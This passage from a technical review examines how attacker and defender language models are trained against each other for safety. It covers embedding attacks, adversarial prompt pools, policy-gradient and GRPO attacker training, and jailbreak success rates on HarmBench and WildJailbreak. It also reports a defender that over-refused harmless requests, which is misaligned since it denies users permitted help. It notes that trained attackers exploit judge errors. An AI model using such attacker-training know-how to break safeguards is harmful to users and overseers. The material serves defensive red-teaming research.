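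B′ is zero for query estimates because each player's estimate is unbiased for its own surrogate loss, the original loss smoothed over that player's variable. Both surrogates remain convex-concave, so the proof still works.

For clipped gradients, Zeng and colleagues use the original loss as the surrogate and limit how fast the clipping bias can change. The table gives their conditions for matching unbiased SGDA, with step sizes of order 1/√T and constants omitted. The last column gives the conditions for a total error of order 1/√n on new data, with T proportional to n.

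| Method | Same stability | Error of order 1/√n on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Query estimates | d directions per estimate | Also a smoothing radius of at most 1/√n |
| Clipped gradients | Threshold of at least T^(1/4) | Threshold of √T |

Both conditions are demanding. Estimating a gradient from queries along d directions takes as many queries as measuring every coordinate separately. Using a single direction is stable only with smaller steps, about 50 times smaller for d = 3,072.

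Clipping is even more restricted. A threshold of order T^(1/4) makes the runs equally stable, but the bound on the training error contains a term that does not shrink, so the model may be stable without fitting the data. The larger threshold removes that term by making clipping rare or impossible. If the squared gradients average at most G² over n examples, no single gradient can be longer than G√n. For L = 1 and T = n, a threshold of G√T therefore never clips a gradient.

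The experiments used fixed thresholds between 0.1 and 1. On three small classification datasets, query-based and clipped SGDA had stability and test performance similar to plain SGDA's. On generative adversarial networks, which the theorems do not cover, clipped SGDA was more stable than plain SGDA. None of these tests involved adversarial perturbations.

### Language models: embeddings and stored prompts

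A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attacker cannot move a token a small distance along a gradient. But the model turns each token into a vector, called an embedding, and backpropagation gives the exact gradient of the loss with respect to that vector. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues proposed adversarial training that perturbs the embeddings instead of the text.

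Training on perturbed embeddings is essentially training on projected gradient attacks with a different kind of input, and an unfinished attack biases the weight gradient in the same way. A new difficulty is that the perturbed vectors usually correspond to no text. The worst-case loss over a ball of embeddings is an upper bound on the loss for any prompt inside the ball, but it gives no guarantee about prompts outside the ball, including rewordings with the same meaning.

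R2D2, another defence from 2024, works with actual text. It keeps a pool of adversarial prompts and keeps improving them as the model changes, much as ATTA does with image perturbations. The gradient on a prompt drawn at random from the pool is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss over the pool. As with images, this doesn't make it a good estimate of the gradient of the worst-case loss if the stored attacks are out of date.

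Old attacks can still be useful in training because the defender may forget how to resist them. *DACE* (2026) measures forgetting as the rise in the success rate of earlier attacks, and counters it by replaying them to the defender. If a fixed share of each batch comes from the replay pool, the gradient is biased for the current attacker's prompts but unbiased for the mixture of old and new ones, which is the better objective when the defender has to resist both.

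### The policy gradient

Another approach trains a second language model to write the attacks. This attacker gives each prompt x a probability π(x), and a judge, usually another model, gives each attempt a reward r(x). The reward might be 1 if the defender's answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The attacker tries to raise the average reward J, the sum of π(x)r(x) over all prompts. Since ∇π = π∇log π,

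∇J = Σ π(x) r(x) ∇log π(x),

which is the average of r(x)∇log π(x) over prompts drawn from the attacker. This is the policy gradient. It needs no gradient through the text, the defender or the judge.

The estimate is unbiased if the prompts come from the current attacker and the answers come from the current defender. Subtracting a constant from the reward leaves the estimate's average unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero, and a well-chosen constant reduces the variance. The attacker is trained on the reward the judge assigns, so if the judge makes mistakes, the attacker learns to exploit them even when the gradients are unbiased.

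Generating text is slow, so trainers often take several gradient steps on the same samples. Suppose the attacker chooses between prompt A, which earns a reward of 1, and prompt B, which earns 0, and picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The true gradient of the expected reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p). Suppose also that the samples were drawn when p was 0.2, and that p is now 0.5, which makes the true gradient 0.25.

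| Treatment of the old samples | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| Use them unchanged | 0.10 |
| Multiply by the ratio of new to old probability | 0.25 |
| The same, with the ratio clipped at 1.2 | 0 |

The ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for prompt A, and multiplying by it removes the bias. But such ratios can become very large when the old attacker rarely chose a prompt, so most methods clip them. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), for example, uses a clipping range of 0.2. Once the ratio for a successful prompt passes 1.2, the gradient of the clipped objective is zero. Clipping deliberately biases the gradient to limit how far one set of samples can move the model.

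A common way of normalising rewards also changes the attacker's objective. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If an attack on a request succeeds with probability p and the groups are large, the division multiplies the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This factor is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, so the attacker follows the gradient of the sum of 2 arcsin √p over requests instead of the sum of the success rates. An improvement on a request with a 1% success rate counts five times as much as the same improvement at 50%.

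With small groups, the hard requests often contribute nothing. If 1% of attempts succeed, 85% of groups of 16 contain no success, so every reward in those groups is the same and the gradient is zero. Wang and colleagues give extra weight to tasks on which the defender's reward varies most, which partly offsets the division for the defender.

### Training both models

In MAGIC, the defender takes several steps against a frozen attacker, then the attacker takes several against the frozen defender. Every step uses new samples, so neither player trains against an outdated version of the other. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a similar schedule, with two attacker updates for each defender update.

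AgentSafeEvo simultaneously updates a defender that uses software tools, such as search, and an attacker that writes whole tasks for it. In each iteration, the current models play against each other, and both learn from the same interactions. Both policy gradients are evaluated at the models' parameters before the update, so both models can use the same samples without the bias that reusing them would cause in alternating updates. Sharing samples also saves computation, as sharing a backward pass does in adversarial training on images.

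Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), uses a single model as both attacker and defender. It adds the two roles' losses and updates the shared weights once. The combined step need not be the gradient of any function. Suppose the weights are (s, t) and the defender's reward is the product of s, as used by the attacker, and t, as used by the defender. The attacker's role contributes (−t, 0) and the defender's contributes (0, s), so the total is (−t, s). This direction is at right angles to (s, t), so the weights move in circles, as in the bilinear game.

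*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvGame, which trains two separate models jointly. The judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one, and both models learn from these preferences. Training also penalizes each model for moving away from its original version. This penalty makes each model's objective strongly concave in the probabilities of the possible texts, much as an entropy term does for group weights. But it does not make the objective concave in the network weights, so the convergence proofs for SGDA still do not apply.

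AdvGame draws its samples from a moving average of past weights instead of the current weights. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded when Paulus and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. The requests come from two collections, HarmBench and WildJailbreak, and are disguised.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 |
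| Attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1 | 16.6 |
| Judge scores single answers | 14.1 | 30.8 |
| Samples from current weights | 19.9 | 49.5 |

The freshest samples gave the worst results. Paulus and colleagues suggest that current samples make each model overfit to its opponent's latest changes. Old samples also do less harm with preference losses than with the policy gradient, because a preference loss has the same best solution whichever model generated the samples, provided the model being trained is flexible enough and the samples cover all answers. It is unclear how old the samples were, because at the stated setting of 0.95 the printed formula gives the newest weights 95% of the average, while the description of 0.95 as a decay rate suggests 5%.

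### What the comparisons show about update order

The table gives attack success in per cent for several experiments that compare a trained attacker with a fixed one. The models, judges and benchmarks differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable. Self-RedTeam's fixed opponent is a static set of attacks, and the AgentSafeEvo figures exclude the extra task weighting.

| System | Updates | Benchmark | Fixed attacker | Trained attacker |
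|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSafeEvo | Simultaneous | Agent-SafetyBench | 31.0 | 22.9 |
| AdvGame | Simultaneous | WildJailbreak | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | Shared model | WildJailbreak | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| MAGIC | Turn by turn | WildJailbreak | 12.7 | 19.8 |

*From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025) likewise reports that freezing the attacker raised attack success by 12.8% relative to the full system.

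MAGIC is the exception, but training against its fixed attacker produced a defender that refused too often. That defender complied with 81.2% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 94.5% for one trained against an adapting attacker. Its instruction-following score was also about ten points lower.

A trained attacker can also come to rely on one tactic. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. Self-play took 44–48% longer than training only the defender, mostly because the model had to write new prompts.

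It is doubtful whether any of these games reach an equilibrium. Liu et al. and Wen et al. both prove that the defender is safe at equilibrium, as measured by the reward. But in AgentSafeEvo, the final attacker still succeeded 49.82% of the time against the final defender, down from 92.59% against the original model.

*CHASE* (2026) interprets a fall in the defender's gains, from 23 to 10 percentage points per round, as a sign of convergence. The gains may instead have shrunk because the attacker was producing worse training material. Over three rounds, raw attack success rose from 51% to 76%, but the average convincingness of the successful attacks fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5.

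None of these experiments isolates the update order. MAGIC, which updates the players in turn, and AdvGame, which updates them jointly, both outperform Self-RedTeam, but both also use separate models and different rewards. Paulus and colleagues criticise alternating training as inefficient and potentially unstable, but they compare their own method with a fixed attacker. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* varies the attacker's learning rate and freezes the defender, but keeps the same update order. A direct test would hold the models, rewards, learning rates and number of samples constant, and change only whether the second player trains against the first player's old or new version.
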